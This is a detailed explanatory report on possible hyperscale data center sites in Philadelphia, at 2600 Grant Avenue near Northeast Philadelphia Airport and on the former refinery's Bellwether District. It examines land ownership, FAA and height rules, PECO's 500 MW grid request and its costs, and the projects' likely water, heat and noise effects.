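The 2600 block of Grant Avenue is probably between Blue Grass Road and Ashton Road. LoopNet's *Property Record* for 2501 Grant Avenue places a 121,200-square-foot warehouse at the corner of Blue Grass Road, and LoopNet lists another warehouse at 2900, on the corner of Ashton Road. The warehouse at 2501 is zoned I-1, Philadelphia's class for light industry, but the city-owned land could be in a different industrial class.

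Private developers also want to build on this stretch of Grant Avenue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Crow Holdings had bought 2748 Grant Avenue for a warehouse, partly because it is close to Interstate 95. The company thinks buildings of about 250,000 square feet or less work best in cities, since million-square-foot projects cost too much there. If the city wanted an industrial tenant for its own land, it could probably find one other than a data center.

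It isn't certain that the land belongs to the airport, because "by the airport" could mean next to it or on it. This matters because federal rules limit what a city can do with airport property. The city's Department of Aviation owns and runs Northeast Philadelphia Airport, which has frontage on Grant Avenue, according to the City of Philadelphia's *Photovoltaic Renewable Energy System Potential at Northeast Philadelphia Airport (PNE)* (2019). The airport also has many tenants unrelated to flying, including a bank, an ice rink and a police station. Another is a Wawa convenience store that opened at Grant Avenue and Blue Grass Road in 2006, according to the Philadelphia Department of Aviation's *History*. Airport land therefore reaches at least one end of the likely block.

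The zoning is weak evidence that the site is not airport property. Philadelphia has a special zoning district for airports, called SP-AIR, and the planners said that 2600 Grant Avenue was zoned for industry. But the city may well have left some airport land in industrial districts, so on balance the site is more likely than not to be airport property. City documents also disagree about the airport's total size. The 2019 document gives about 1,026 acres, while *Department of Aviation’s Northeast Philadelphia Airport (PNE)* (Brewer, 2023) gives 1,150. The 124-acre difference is about three times the planners' 40-acre minimum. A deed or the airport's official layout plan would settle whether the site is part of the airport.

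### Earlier plans for spare airport land

No earlier plan for 2600 Grant Avenue has come up in the debate, but the city has spent years looking for a site for solar panels at the airport. Its consultants, HMMH, reported in 2019 that airport staff had considered five locations and found only one promising, on open land northwest of the terminal. The problems with the other four included runway protection areas, existing structures, possible obstructions to aircraft, long electrical connections and land that the airport might want later. A data center could run into most of the same problems, and it would be much taller than solar panels.

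In the solar study, HMMH estimated that 1.55 MW of panels could cover about 75% of the airport's electricity needs. At a typical output for this part of the country, those panels would produce roughly 2,000 megawatt-hours a year, which implies that the airport uses about 2,600. A 100 MW data center at full power would use that much in 26 hours. There was a recently upgraded substation near the terminal parking lot, but one adequate for the airport would almost certainly be far too small for a hyperscale data center.

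The panels had still not been installed by October 2023, when John Brewer, the airport's operations manager, listed a new request for solar proposals among its future projects. Tenants had asked for other things, including a hotel for flight crews and trainee helicopter pilots.

### Howell's answer in July

Octavia Howell, the Planning Commission's director, told the July protesters that the commission had "not been asked to consider" the Grant Avenue site.

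Howell would probably have known about an application, but perhaps not about an early inquiry. A company interested in airport land might well call the Department of Aviation or the city's commerce officials first, and by "we" she may have meant only the planners. The officials denied in September that there was any proposal, which makes a serious approach to the city less likely, though an informal phone call to another department wouldn't count as a proposal.

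The Philadelphia Inquirer didn't report the protesters' specific reasons for objecting to the use of public land. One reasonable objection is that the city would have a conflict of interest, because it would collect rent from a data center while its inspectors enforced the rules on noise, air pollution and building safety there. Residents may also feel that public land should serve the people who live nearby, as a library or park would. However, they have more ways to stop a data center on public land than on private land, because elected officials would have to agree to the deal.

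### How a developer could get the land

A recent lease at the airport is the best guide to how this might work. The city wanted a second company to provide fuel, hangars and other services to private planes. It asked for bids, required an investment of at least $10 million and chose SARs Trilogy, Brewer reported. In October 2023, city officials were finalizing the lease.

The lease then needed the City Council's permission. A May 2024 bill authorized the city's procurement commissioner to sign the lease with Aero Center Northeast Philadelphia, LLC, the company set up for the project (Philadelphia City Council, 2024). The bill went to the Committee on Transportation and Public Utilities, and the Council passed it. The Federal Permitting Dashboard appears to list the same project, which it describes as a terminal and four hangars on about 20 undeveloped acres in the southeast corner of the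 airfield.

A data center on Grant Avenue would probably go through a similar process, although a company could also approach the city before the city requested bids. In the Aero Center case, the city had chosen a company and was finishing the lease about seven months before the bill reached the Council. Opponents of a data center who waited for a Council hearing could likewise find that city officials had already agreed to most of the terms. A public request for bids would be a much earlier warning.

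If the land turns out not to belong to the airport, another department and committee would probably handle the deal. The City of Philadelphia's *Public Hearing Notice* (2025), for example, announced a Committee on Public Property and Public Works hearing on several bills, including one that would let the commissioner of public property change the terms of a lease at 2401 Walnut Street. Since the Council scheduled a public hearing on a change to an existing lease, it would be very surprising if a 40-acre data center went ahead without one.

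Large land deals can also go through the Philadelphia Authority for Industrial Development (PAID), a public body that can take ownership of property as part of a development. The City of Philadelphia's *Arena Proposal* (2024) describes a plan to transfer private land to the city through PAID and then lease it to the developer of a downtown basketball arena. The Council had to approve an initial package of 11 ordinances and resolutions. At the Council's request, the city published the drafts for 30 days before anyone introduced them. The team later abandoned the arena. Residents could ask for the same 30-day period for a data center, but they might not get it.

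Brian O'Neill, the Republican councilmember for the 10th District, would have a lot of influence over a data center on Grant Avenue because Philadelphia's Council, by custom, usually follows the wishes of the district's member on land deals. If he opposed the project, the mayor would have trouble getting the votes for it. Civic Philly's *Zoning* (2026) places a nearby property, 2801 Grant Avenue, in his district, and the Council's record of the Aero Center bill includes his name. (He is not the Brian O'Neill who wanted to build data centers in Upper Merion.)

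### If it is airport land

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has helped pay for the airport and sets conditions on how the city uses airport property. The city generally has to keep airport land available for aviation if the airport needs it, and a data center is not an aviation use. Before selling airport land for other uses, the city has had to ask the FAA for a release from these conditions.

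The city has sought to sell airport land in the Northeast before. In Federal Register (2018), the FAA gave notice of a request to release 8.36 vacant acres off Academy Road for stores and a golf club's maintenance building. The land had been bought with federal money. The city had to show that the airport had no present or future need for it, and the FAA had to complete an environmental review. The FAA invited public comments, but they were due on February 27, the same day the notice appeared.

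Land that the city bought with its own money can also need an FAA release. An earlier FAA notice, which Justia (2011) reproduces, concerned a car dealership's lot on Roosevelt Boulevard that the city had bought in 1945. The lot didn't touch the rest of the airport. Congress narrowed the FAA's authority over nonaviation land in 2018, so the agency might have less say today, especially over land bought without federal help.

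The city would still face federal oversight if it leased the land instead of selling it. It expected that the solar panels would have to fit the airport's layout plan and comply with federal environmental law. City aviation planners check nonaviation projects against the layout plan and help change the plan where necessary (Philadelphia Department of Aviation, 2024). A data center could be compatible with the airport only if the land was not needed for hangars, taxiways or safety areas.

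The city would have to spend a data center's rent on the airport, so it couldn't use the money for schools or libraries, although it could still collect taxes from the company. The same principle applied to both land sales, in which the city had to charge fair market value and spend the proceeds on the airport.

The Department of Aviation, however, could have a strong financial reason to consider a data center. The Philadelphia Code's *Leases of Airport Facilities* calls for the "greatest possible revenue" from the city's airports, as far as is compatible with their usefulness. A 2024 city ordinance moved responsibility for these leases from the Department of Commerce to the Department of Aviation. A data center operator could probably outbid a warehouse company for the land if it could get enough electricity there.

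### Building height

Height limits would apply whether the site is on airport land or just beside it. Under a federal regulation known as Part 77, a builder near an airport of this kind must notify the FAA of any structure that would rise above an imaginary slope. The slope starts at the nearest point of a runway and climbs one foot for every 100 feet of distance. On level ground, a 60-foot data center within 6,000 feet of a runway would require FAA notice. The Department of Aviation tells planners to allow 45 days for the FAA's review.

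After a developer notifies the FAA of a planned building, the agency studies whether the building's exact position and height would make it a hazard to aircraft. The notice requirement alone doesn't mean the building is too tall. Philadelphia also has airport hazard zoning. A developer who wants an exception must notify the Department of Aviation at least 15 days before the hearing, and the Zoning Board must give "substantial weight" to the department's safety concerns.

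The height limits would probably make a data center lower rather than prevent its construction. Leonardo, a helicopter manufacturer, already has a 203,775-square-foot production building at the airport, about twice the planners' minimum size for a hyperscale data center. On 40 acres, a developer could spread a data center over one or two floors. The limits are unlikely to ease soon, because the airport began a three-year reconstruction of its secondary runway in 2026.

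### The city's power to refuse

The city can block a data center on Grant Avenue by declining to sell or lease the land. It doesn't need a moratorium or a new zoning category, and a developer would have little basis for a lawsuit. Federal rules require airports to give aviation businesses fair access, but they don't give a data center company a right to a lease. At the Bellwether District, the city could stop a data center only by using its regulatory powers, such as changing the zoning or refusing a permit that the developer didn't qualify for, and HRP could challenge those decisions in court.

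A moratorium would therefore make more difference at the refinery than on Grant Avenue. The campaign still has a reason to include both sites. If the city refused a data center as the landowner, a later mayor and Council could reverse that decision for a good enough offer. A three-year moratorium would at least force them to repeal a law first.

The city could also lose this control by accident. If it sold the land to a warehouse developer without conditions, the new owner could later build a data center, subject only to zoning and permits. A lease that limited the tenant's use of the land would prevent this, as would a deed restriction like the one Sunoco put on the refinery, if it specifically ruled out data centers.

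## The request for 500 megawatts in PECO's grid filings

An unnamed customer has asked PECO for up to 500 MW of power in Philadelphia, and PECO plans to deliver it through a new substation called Bellwether. This is the best public evidence that someone wants to build a hyperscale data center in the city, although PECO has not said what the power is for. The request concerns the refinery land, not Grant Avenue.

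### How PECO brings a project to PJM

A substation for one large customer is usually a "supplemental" project, meaning the local utility wants it but PJM's regional planning doesn't require it. PJM's *Attachment M-3 Additional Procedures for Planning Supplemental Projects and Asset Management Projects* (2024) makes the utility responsible for planning and building such projects. It also sets out the M-3 process, which governs how the utility discusses its plans in public.

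PECO first presents a need, such as a customer whose request is too big for the existing lines. At a later meeting it presents a solution, with a cost and a completion date. It posts its slides 10 days before each meeting, and stakeholders have 10 days afterwards to comment. Before PECO posts its final choice, an analysis has to show that the project would not harm the rest of the grid. After another chance for comments, PECO includes the project in its local plan and submits the plan to PJM. This can happen long after PECO presents the need. PECO (2025) submitted its plan for that year on September 26, and the plan included a project at the Neshaminy substation with a need number from 2024.

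PJM has a limited role. It reviews the needs, checks that the solutions cause no harm and runs the meetings, according to *Attachment M-3 Process* by two of its engineers, Spatafore and Bensala (2026). Local plans become part of the regional plan without the approval of PJM's Board, according to a letter on the website of OPSI (2020), the organization of state utility regulators in PJM's region. The Board does decide on baseline projects, which the regional grid needs to stay reliable, and PJM (2026) staff sent it recommendations on those in July. If the Bellwether substation appears in PJM's regional plan, that won't mean PJM has judged the customer to be serious or the expense worthwhile.

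### What the customer asked for

The request is numbered PE-2025-008. On November 4, 2025, PECO (2025) told PJM's Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee that a new customer in the Philadelphia area wanted 75 MW in 2027 and 500 MW in 2029, more than the existing equipment could supply. By April 7, 2026, when PECO (2026) presented its solution, the customer wanted 140 MW in 2029 and 500 MW in 2034.

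PECO's construction schedule explains the five-year delay at least as well as a loss of interest by the customer would. PECO doesn't expect to finish all the new equipment until September 2032, so it could not have supplied 500 MW in 2029. The customer also nearly doubled its initial load, which would be unusual if it were about to drop out.

PECO would begin with a temporary 230-kilovolt line branching off an existing line between its Elmwood and Grays Ferry substations. The temporary line would be radial, so power could reach the customer by only one route. A single fault could cut it off, and few data center operators would want to depend on that for long. By June 2031, PECO would build the Bellwether substation on another existing line, which runs from Island Road to the Navy Yard, and connect the customer to the substation with two new feeds.

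The substation would have 20 circuit breakers, automatic switches that isolate faulty equipment. PECO would use three breakers for every two lines, so it could take one out for repair without disconnecting anyone. Twenty seems like a lot for this customer, since PECO's plan for a 600 MW customer at Fairless Hills, in Bucks County, has only 11. In this arrangement, 20 breakers can serve about 13 connections, but the two feeds and the two halves of the existing line account for only four of them. PECO may intend to connect more of its own lines there or leave room for other customers in the district.

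Adding 500 MW in one place also puts more load on equipment elsewhere, so PECO listed five sets of reinforcements to keep the grid within its planning standards. The reinforcements cost twice as much as the connection.

| Work | Cost ($ million) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary line to the customer | 2.5 | December 2029 |
| Bellwether substation and two feeds | 172.0 | June 2031 |
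| New 10-mile line from the Navy Yard to Richmond | 181.3 | September 2032 |
| Switches and relays at Plymouth Meeting | 1.7 | December 2028 |
| Transformer metering and cable at Whitpain | 1.1 | June 2030 |
| Rebuilt 2-mile line from Trainer to Chichester | 18.0 | June 2029 |
| Rebuilt lines between Claymont, Edgemoor and Linwood | 145.4 | June 2031 |
| **Total** | **522.0** | |

In the trade press, RTO Insider's *PJM PC/TEAC Briefs* (2026), which covered the April meeting, described a $174.5 million project to build a substation. The whole plan costs three times as much. The smaller figure is the sum of the first two rows and is correct for connecting the customer, but PECO couldn't supply the full 500 MW within its own standards for that price.

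PECO might build some of this without the customer. The most expensive item is the line from the Navy Yard to the Richmond substation, about half of it underground. One reason PECO gave for building a new line instead of upgrading what exists is that it expects the Navy Yard to need a third source of power at 230 kilovolts. If that need doesn't depend on the customer, PECO could build the line anyway.

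The total could also rise. In August, PECO (2026) reported that the Richmond substation, where the new line would end, is cramped and difficult to maintain, and a redesign there could affect the cost of the line. In June, PECO (2026) proposed two more upgrades at Whitpain, for $3.3 million and $55.7 million. Its reasons included the age of the equipment there and the company's ability to serve current and new customers. PECO listed both as separate needs, so the $522.0 million does not include them.

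### Is the customer a data center?

PECO has not named the customer or its business. The location is much clearer, because the lines that PECO would use connect substations on either side of the old refinery, and the name of the Bellwether substation matches that of the Bellwether District.

The amount of power requested makes a data center likely. TerraPower's isotope plant and DrinkPAK's cannery would together probably need no more than a few tens of megawatts. Aluminum smelters and large hydrogen plants can use 500 MW, but HRP doesn't appear to have mentioned either as a possible tenant.

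RTO Insider reported that the substation would serve "a data center and biotech company" in the Bellwether District. The biotech company is almost certainly TerraPower, whose lease had become public the month before. Neither business appears in PECO's slides. The reporter may have heard about them from Exelon's presenter, which would nearly confirm the data center, or may have inferred their involvement from recent news. PECO described one customer and RTO Insider described two companies, but they could both be right if HRP itself had requested the power on behalf of several tenants.

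Perrin was more cautious in Inside Climate News in August, calling the data center "hypothetical." Perrin attributed the news about the substation to "an April briefing," which was probably RTO Insider's. The two articles should therefore count as one piece of evidence that the substation is for a data center.

A request from a customer at Fairless Hills is a useful precedent. In October 2025, PECO (2025) described it in almost the same words, saying that a new customer wanted 250 MW in 2027 and 600 MW in 2028. PECO again named no customer and planned nearly the same solution, with temporary lines first and a substation later. But it also needed the state's approval for the temporary lines, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission wrote in its approval order that they would run to a "customer owned data center" in Falls Township. The customer is very likely Amazon, which Utility Dive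 reported has a contract with PECO for a planned data center in the same township.

PECO's silence about the Philadelphia customer is therefore normal and isn't evidence against a data center. A state filing for the temporary line could be the first official document to settle whether the customer is a data center. Residents would have to watch for it, because these cases attract little attention. Nobody protested against the Falls Township lines, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission approved them without a hearing. The same happened with a line of about 400 feet to the Green Fig data center in Chester County, according to another commission order.

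City officials could still truthfully say in September that there was no data center proposal, because a customer can ask PECO for power without telling the city, and PECO can design a substation before anyone applies for a building permit. The first 140 MW isn't due until 2029, so a developer could wait another year or two before filing anything with the city. A three-year moratorium starting now would end in late 2029, about when the temporary line is due. It would probably delay the first phase, but not necessarily the full 500 MW in 2034.

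HRP's position is a little harder to reconcile with the filings, since a landowner would normally know about a 500 MW connection to its property. But the company has never denied talking to data center companies. In December 2025, after PECO had presented the request, HRP said it was entertaining such conversations.

### How much electricity is 500 MW?

A customer that drew 500 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year would use 4.38 million megawatt-hours, or 4.38 terawatt-hours (TWh). Data centers rarely run at their maximum all year, and one that averaged 70% of 500 MW would use about 3.1 TWh.

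Philadelphia has about 670,000 households. If each uses 7,000 to 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, the city's homes use 4.7 to 6.7 TWh in total. A data center running at the full 500 MW all year would use between two-thirds and nine-tenths as much. Homes account for a little under 40% of national electricity consumption. If the same is true in Philadelphia, the whole city, including its offices, hospitals, factories and trains, uses 12 to 18 TWh a year. By this rough estimate, the data center alone would raise the city's electricity use by between a quarter and slightly more than a third.

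PJM covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and 500 MW is only 0.3% of the record demand of 168,000 MW it reached in July 2026. But PJM has very little new supply. In its second-quarter earnings call, Exelon (2026) reported that PJM's latest auction for future generating capacity fell about 6,800 MW short of what the region needs for reliability and attracted only 525 MW of new capacity. The Philadelphia customer could use almost all of that new capacity by itself. Exelon has a reason to emphasize the shortage because it wants its utilities to own power plants, but the auction results come from PJM.

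### Who would pay for the equipment

Shawmar Pitts of Philly Thrive said in June that ordinary customers pay for new grid equipment. By default, they do pay for much of it. When a utility's project enters PJM's regional plan, the utility adds the cost to its transmission rates, which all its customers pay, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The group counted 16 projects to connect data centers in Pennsylvania in PJM's 2024 plan, with a total cost of $491.8 million, which is less than the cost of PECO's plan for one customer in Philadelphia.

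Philadelphians might not share in the whole cost. The $145.4 million item includes lines in Delaware that belong to Delmarva Power, another Exelon utility. Under the usual method, Delmarva's customers would pay for those lines. If Delmarva covered the entire item, PECO's share would be $376.6 million.

The data center would pay transmission rates too, and its payments would be large. Other customers would gain if those payments exceeded the yearly cost of the equipment and lose if they fell short. If owning the equipment costs 12% of its price each year, for financing, profit, taxes, depreciation and upkeep, the $522.0 million plan would cost about $63 million a year. To cover that, the data center would have to pay roughly $125,000 per megawatt per year at 500 MW, or almost $450,000 at 140 MW. The riskiest time for other customers would therefore be from about 2031 to 2034, when PECO has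 built most of the equipment but the data center may not yet be using its full 500 MW.

Exelon tries to reduce this risk with contracts called transmission security agreements. A large customer promises a minimum amount of transmission revenue, puts up collateral and pays the shortfall if it uses less power than planned. Exelon says these agreements have secured more than $1 billion in protections for other customers. PECO's agreement with Amazon was the first, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission rates, approved it in late 2025.

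FERC presumed the contract was reasonable because two independent companies had negotiated it freely, so it did not closely examine whether Amazon's promise was large enough. That legal presumption applies unless a contract seriously harms the public. Commissioner Judy Chang voted for approval but objected that Amazon's guarantee is not tied to the cost of the upgrades. She suggested using FERC's "higher of" policy, which makes a new customer pay the ordinary rate or the full cost of the upgrades built for it, whichever is higher. In the example above, if the ordinary rate were $80,000 per megawatt, the data center would pay $125,000 and nobody else's rates would go up. Without that policy, other customers might have to cover the difference.

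No agreement with the Philadelphia customer is publicly known. PECO would have to file one with FERC, but the filing might not reveal much. ComEd, Exelon's utility in northern Illinois, redacted key information about the project in a similar filing. Pennsylvania's utility commission controls the terms of retail service, so it could add its own protections, and it has proposed model rules for large customers. The governor's August order may also help. It gives preferential treatment on permits to developers who accept the state's standards (Howland, 2026, *Pennsylvania dangles permitting carrot for data centers that bring their own power*).

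### Would bills go up by hundreds of dollars?

Hannah Sassaman of People's Tech Project told the September rally that data centers could add hundreds or thousands of dollars to electricity bills. The equipment for this customer would add less than that in a single year. If the data center paid nothing and PECO's roughly 1.7 million electricity customers split the full $63 million a year equally, each would pay about $37 a year. Most homes would pay less, because businesses use more power. The cost could reach hundreds of dollars over a decade or so, but only in a very bad case, such as PECO building everything for a customer that never arrived.

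The cost of generation could add much more to bills than the cost of the wires. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year, and the clearing price applies to nearly all the capacity PJM buys. Rising demand from data centers therefore makes capacity more expensive for everyone, including households. Two recent auctions totaled $30.8 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $16.6 billion of that to existing and planned data centers, Utility Dive reported. PJM's region has about 67 million people, so the data center share comes to roughly $250 per person for the two auctions. People pay part of that through higher prices at businesses rather than through their own electricity bills.

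The price may rise further. FERC has capped it at about $330 per megawatt per day, and Exelon said that PJM's simulation gave a price of about $555 without the cap. The cap is due to end after an auction in December 2026. Atlantic City Electric, Exelon's utility in southern New Jersey, estimated that ending the cap could add $14.70 to $23.64 to the average home's monthly bill, Utility Dive reported.

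Sassaman's "hundreds" is therefore realistic if it refers to the combined effect of data centers across the whole region over a year or two. "Thousands" would take many years or much higher prices. Neither figure fairly estimates the effect of one data center in Philadelphia, which would cause only a small part of the increase.

A Philadelphia moratorium would also do little about this cost, because a 500 MW data center would have much the same effect on PJM's auction if it were built in Ohio, and Philadelphians would still pay the higher price. The moratorium could spare PECO's customers some of the cost of the wires, but only if the data center moved outside PECO's territory and not just to the suburbs.

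A transmission security agreement wouldn't help much with generation either. In Amazon's case, the market monitor complained that PECO had tested whether its lines could serve the data center, but that neither PECO nor PJM had tested whether there would be enough generating capacity (S&P Global, 2025). FERC replied that generation was outside the scope of the case, and it would probably say the same about a similar agreement in Philadelphia.

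### How often requests lapse

Many large requests for power are never fulfilled. At the same meeting in November 2025, PECO presented a request from a customer in Limerick, northwest of the city, for 100 MW in 2029 and 750 MW in 2032. PECO withdrew it nine months later without having presented a solution. The Philadelphia request, next on PECO's numbered list, had progressed further, and PECO did not withdraw it that day.

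PECO (2026) had also made no changes to the request in May, when it presented other projects, or in June. It doesn't appear to have changed or withdrawn the request between August and early December, or to have submitted the project in a local plan. PECO submitted its 2025 plan in September. If it kept to that schedule this year, the project may have missed the 2026 plan, though PECO could need more time to finish the design.

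Exelon's estimates of future demand have fallen sharply. In late 2025, it counted 18 gigawatts (GW), or 18,000 MW, of data center load as highly probable across its utilities. The customers had paid deposits and their projects were in formal stages of engineering, according to Utility Dive's *Exelon seeks power supply role*. By mid-2026, that figure had fallen nearly 40%, to about 11 GW. Exelon's broader pipeline, which includes projects that its utilities are studying or about to study, fell from about 43 GW to 25 GW between its May and July earnings calls. The high-probability figure was still about 11 GW at the end of October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Exelon Q3 2026* (2026).

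Jeanne Jones, Exelon's chief financial officer, said the company was weeding out speculative projects. Some of the projects in the missing 7 GW may only be late or waiting for a customer to sign an agreement, so that figure is not exactly a failure rate. But a paid deposit is clearly not reliable evidence that a project will go ahead. Only about 4 GW of the remaining 11 GW had signed agreements and collateral.

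Even a signed agreement may not cost a developer much. ComEd's agreement for a 1.8 GW data center in Joliet, Illinois, was backed by a letter of credit for $1. FERC rejected ComEd's attempt to cancel it, Howland (2026) reported in September in *FERC rejects ComEd's cancellation of PowerHouse Hillwood data center contract*. If PECO signs an agreement with the Philadelphia customer, the amount of collateral will be worth checking.

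Exelon expects about 2 GW of its high-probability load to be in the Mid-Atlantic states, including Pennsylvania. The Fairless Hills customer could account for 600 MW of that. The 2 GW could also include the 500 MW requested in Philadelphia, but Exelon hasn't disclosed whether it does.

PECO's slides list the temporary line and the Bellwether substation as "engineering." This shows that PECO is doing some work on them, but PECO also uses that word for routine replacements of old breakers, so the label is weak evidence that the customer is committed. A signed agreement with real collateral would be much stronger evidence, as would an application to the state for the temporary line. PECO would probably have to apply by 2028 or early 2029 to have that line ready by the end of 2029.

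## Water, cooling and backup generators

Nobody has published an estimate of how much water a data center at the Bellwether District or 2600 Grant Avenue would use. The Philadelphia amounts below are estimates for a data center that draws 500 MW, the amount PECO's unnamed customer wants by 2034. They would apply to Grant Avenue only if somebody planned a data center that large there.

### How a data center gets rid of heat

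Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which must eventually be released outdoors. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides cooling into two stages. In the first, air or liquid carries heat away from the servers. AI servers produce so much heat in a small space that they often need liquid, which circulates through sealed pipes. This closed loop consumes hardly any water once filled.

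The building then has to pass the heat to the outside air. A cooling tower does this by evaporating water, which the operator has to keep replacing. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air over pipes, and needs no water. Some data centers combine the two, running dry for most of the year and evaporating water on the hottest days.

A developer who promises "closed-loop cooling" may be describing only the first stage of the cooling system. Han and colleagues mention a new data center that cools its servers with a closed loop, but whose owner has reserved 8 million gallons of water a day from the local utility for evaporative cooling in hot weather. Residents would need to ask how the developer plans to remove the heat once it leaves the loop.

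Dry cooling saves water but usually takes more electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power that goes to computing. At a PUE of 1.2, every 100 MW of computing needs another 20 MW for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the liters of water consumed on site per kilowatt-hour of computing.

Technology companies report that evaporative cooling can cut a data center's electricity use by 25% to 35%, especially in summer, according to Han and colleagues. The annual savings can be much smaller. In Nevada, one company's data center that used mostly dry cooling had a PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than its evaporatively cooled one.

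The trade-off between water and electricity may be weaker still for AI servers. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) modeled liquid-cooled servers in 19 climate zones, with the cooling water entering at 20 to 50°C. Dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in 75.6% of the combinations of climate and water temperature. Warm water can lose its heat to the outside air without refrigeration, and a dry cooler has no spray pumps to run.

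However, the medians were nearly the same (1.075 against 1.083), and many of the combinations used water warmer than today's typical 30°C. Warmer water also makes the chips draw more power. PUE counts that extra power as computing, so it can make a warm-water system look more efficient than it is.

A developer in Philadelphia might prefer to cool by evaporating water anyway, because electricity is harder to get than water. On a 500 MW connection, lowering the PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 would free about 38 MW for more servers.

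### How much water 500 MW would need

At a PUE of 1.2, a 500 MW data center running at full load would use about 417 MW for computing, or 10 million kilowatt-hours a day. At a commonly quoted US average of 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, it would use 18 million liters, or about 4.8 million gallons, a day. Penn State Extension's *Data Centers and Water Use in Pennsylvania* (2025) repeats the 1.8 figure but warns that the research behind it is unclear. Han and colleagues calculated much lower averages from 2024 company data: 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour for five hyperscale operators and 0.65 for seven companies that rent out data center space.

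| Assumption | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Million gallons a day | Share of the city's average withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonly quoted US average | 1.8 | 4.8 | 1.8% |
| Five hyperscale operators, 2024 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| Microsoft's data centers in Virginia, 2024 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.2% |
| Closed loop, with water used outdoors only above 30°C (86°F) | 0.026 | 0.07 | 0.03% |

The last column gives each amount as a share of the 258 million gallons a day that the city took from the Delaware and Schuylkill rivers in 2024 (Philadelphia Water Department, 2025). The department's undated web page *Drinking Water* gives the amount treated as more than 300 million gallons a day, which would make the shares slightly smaller.

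Microsoft's Virginia figure is probably the best guide to how much water a new data center in Philadelphia would use if its owner tried to save water, since Virginia's climate is only a little warmer. Equinix reports 1.63 for its evaporatively cooled sites, nine times Microsoft's figure, though companies may not all measure water use the same way.

The near-zero value in the table is a median from Zhang and colleagues' model, and it depends heavily on the temperature at which the operator starts evaporating water. The median was 1.214 liters when evaporation started at 1°C, 0.369 at 20°C, and 0.026 at 30°C. For 500 MW, the same equipment would use between about 70,000 and 3.2 million gallons a day. If the city wanted to limit a data center's water use, it would have to set a limit in gallons, because approving a type of cooling system would do little to restrict that use.

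These amounts cover only the water that evaporates. About a quarter of the water a data center takes in goes to the sewer, so the city would have to deliver about a third more than the table shows, or 6.3 million gallons a day in the highest case. Generating a data center's electricity often uses more water than the data center uses on site, but most of that water is not drinking water.

The five million gallons a day that organizers mentioned at their June workshop is a fair upper estimate for 500 MW with evaporative cooling all year. Projected water use for recent plans in the region is far lower. WITF (2025) reported that the developers of two data centers in Lancaster told regulators each would average less than 20,000 gallons a day. A project in Delaware City could use up to 20 million gallons a year, or about 55,000 a day, according to WHYY's *How much water do data centers use?* Developers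 have a reason to give low figures while seeking approval, and water use in a hot July week can be well above the average.

Han and colleagues think those peak days are the main problem for water utilities. A data center's highest daily water use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. They estimate that, outside hot climates, 100 MW of computing with evaporative cooling needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons on a peak day. At that rate, 417 MW would need 2.1 to 10.4 million gallons.

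Philadelphia's treatment plants could probably meet this demand. Their combined design capacity is 668 million gallons a day, more than two and a half times what they took in on an average day in 2024. Queen Lane, the plant with the least spare capacity, could treat 41 million gallons a day more than its average. That is about four times the highest estimate of peak demand, although the margin would shrink in a heat wave, when people use more water.

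A citywide water shortage is unlikely to prevent a data center at either site, but no one has published an analysis of whether the nearby mains could deliver several million gallons a day to one address. The developer might have to pay for larger mains.

### Warming the neighborhood

At the September rally, Hannah Sassaman said data centers could raise a neighborhood's temperature by "5 or 15 degrees." The best direct measurements so far show less warming. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers in the Phoenix area between June and October 2025. Air downwind was 1.3 to 1.6°F warmer on average than air upwind, and at most 4°F warmer. They detected the warming up to a third of a mile away.

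The 15-degree figure may come from a satellite study led by the University of Cambridge. Fortune (2026) reported that land around more than 6,000 data centers had warmed by an average of 3.6°F, and by as much as 16.4°F in some places. But the satellites measured the temperature of the ground and roofs, which can be much hotter than the air.

Judge (2026) argues in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that concrete roofs and parking lots could explain the warming without any heat from the servers. Most of the data centers in the study were only about 10 to 20 MW, too small to heat the land that much. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which sells certification to data center operators, but the objection is sound. The blogger Masley calculated that hot exhaust could account for at most 3% of the warming. If roofs and pavement cause most of the effect, a large warehouse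 on the same land would cause similar warming.

The Phoenix results can't rule out Sassaman's lower figure for Philadelphia, because the largest site there was 169 MW, about a third of 500 MW. By a rough calculation, 500 MW of heat would warm a layer of air 100 meters deep by about 2.5°F if it mixed evenly into the air as a wind of 3 meters per second crossed a site one kilometer wide. On a calm night, with a layer 50 meters deep and a wind of 2 meters per second, the air would warm by about 7.5°F. Hot exhaust also rises, so people on the ground would feel less warming than this. Five degrees is therefore possible close to the building in calm weather, but 15 degrees across a neighborhood is not realistic.

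Cooling towers would warm the air less than dry coolers, because much of the heat leaves as water vapor. The effect on neighbors would also depend on distance. A data center in the southern part of the Bellwether District could be more than a third of a mile from most homes. The 40-acre Grant Avenue site is only about a quarter of a mile across, so the warmer air could easily reach beyond the property line.

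### The hum

Sassaman's warning about "a drone or a hum that never ceases" has better support than her temperature figures. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, reviewed the public record on large data centers and found that most complaints concerned steady tones, usually low, at about 70 to 140 hertz. Fans and transformers both produce tones in this range. A six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute makes a tone of 118 hertz, and American transformers hum at about 120. AI servers run close to full power day and night, so their cooling fans can slow down less often.

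Its noise level is much harder to predict. Reported levels range from 39 decibels to more than 70, but people took the readings at different distances and often with uncalibrated meters. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed measurements of any named hyperscale data center in the United States. Nobody knows what share of data centers bother their neighbors, because quiet ones attract fewer complaints and so rarely enter the record.

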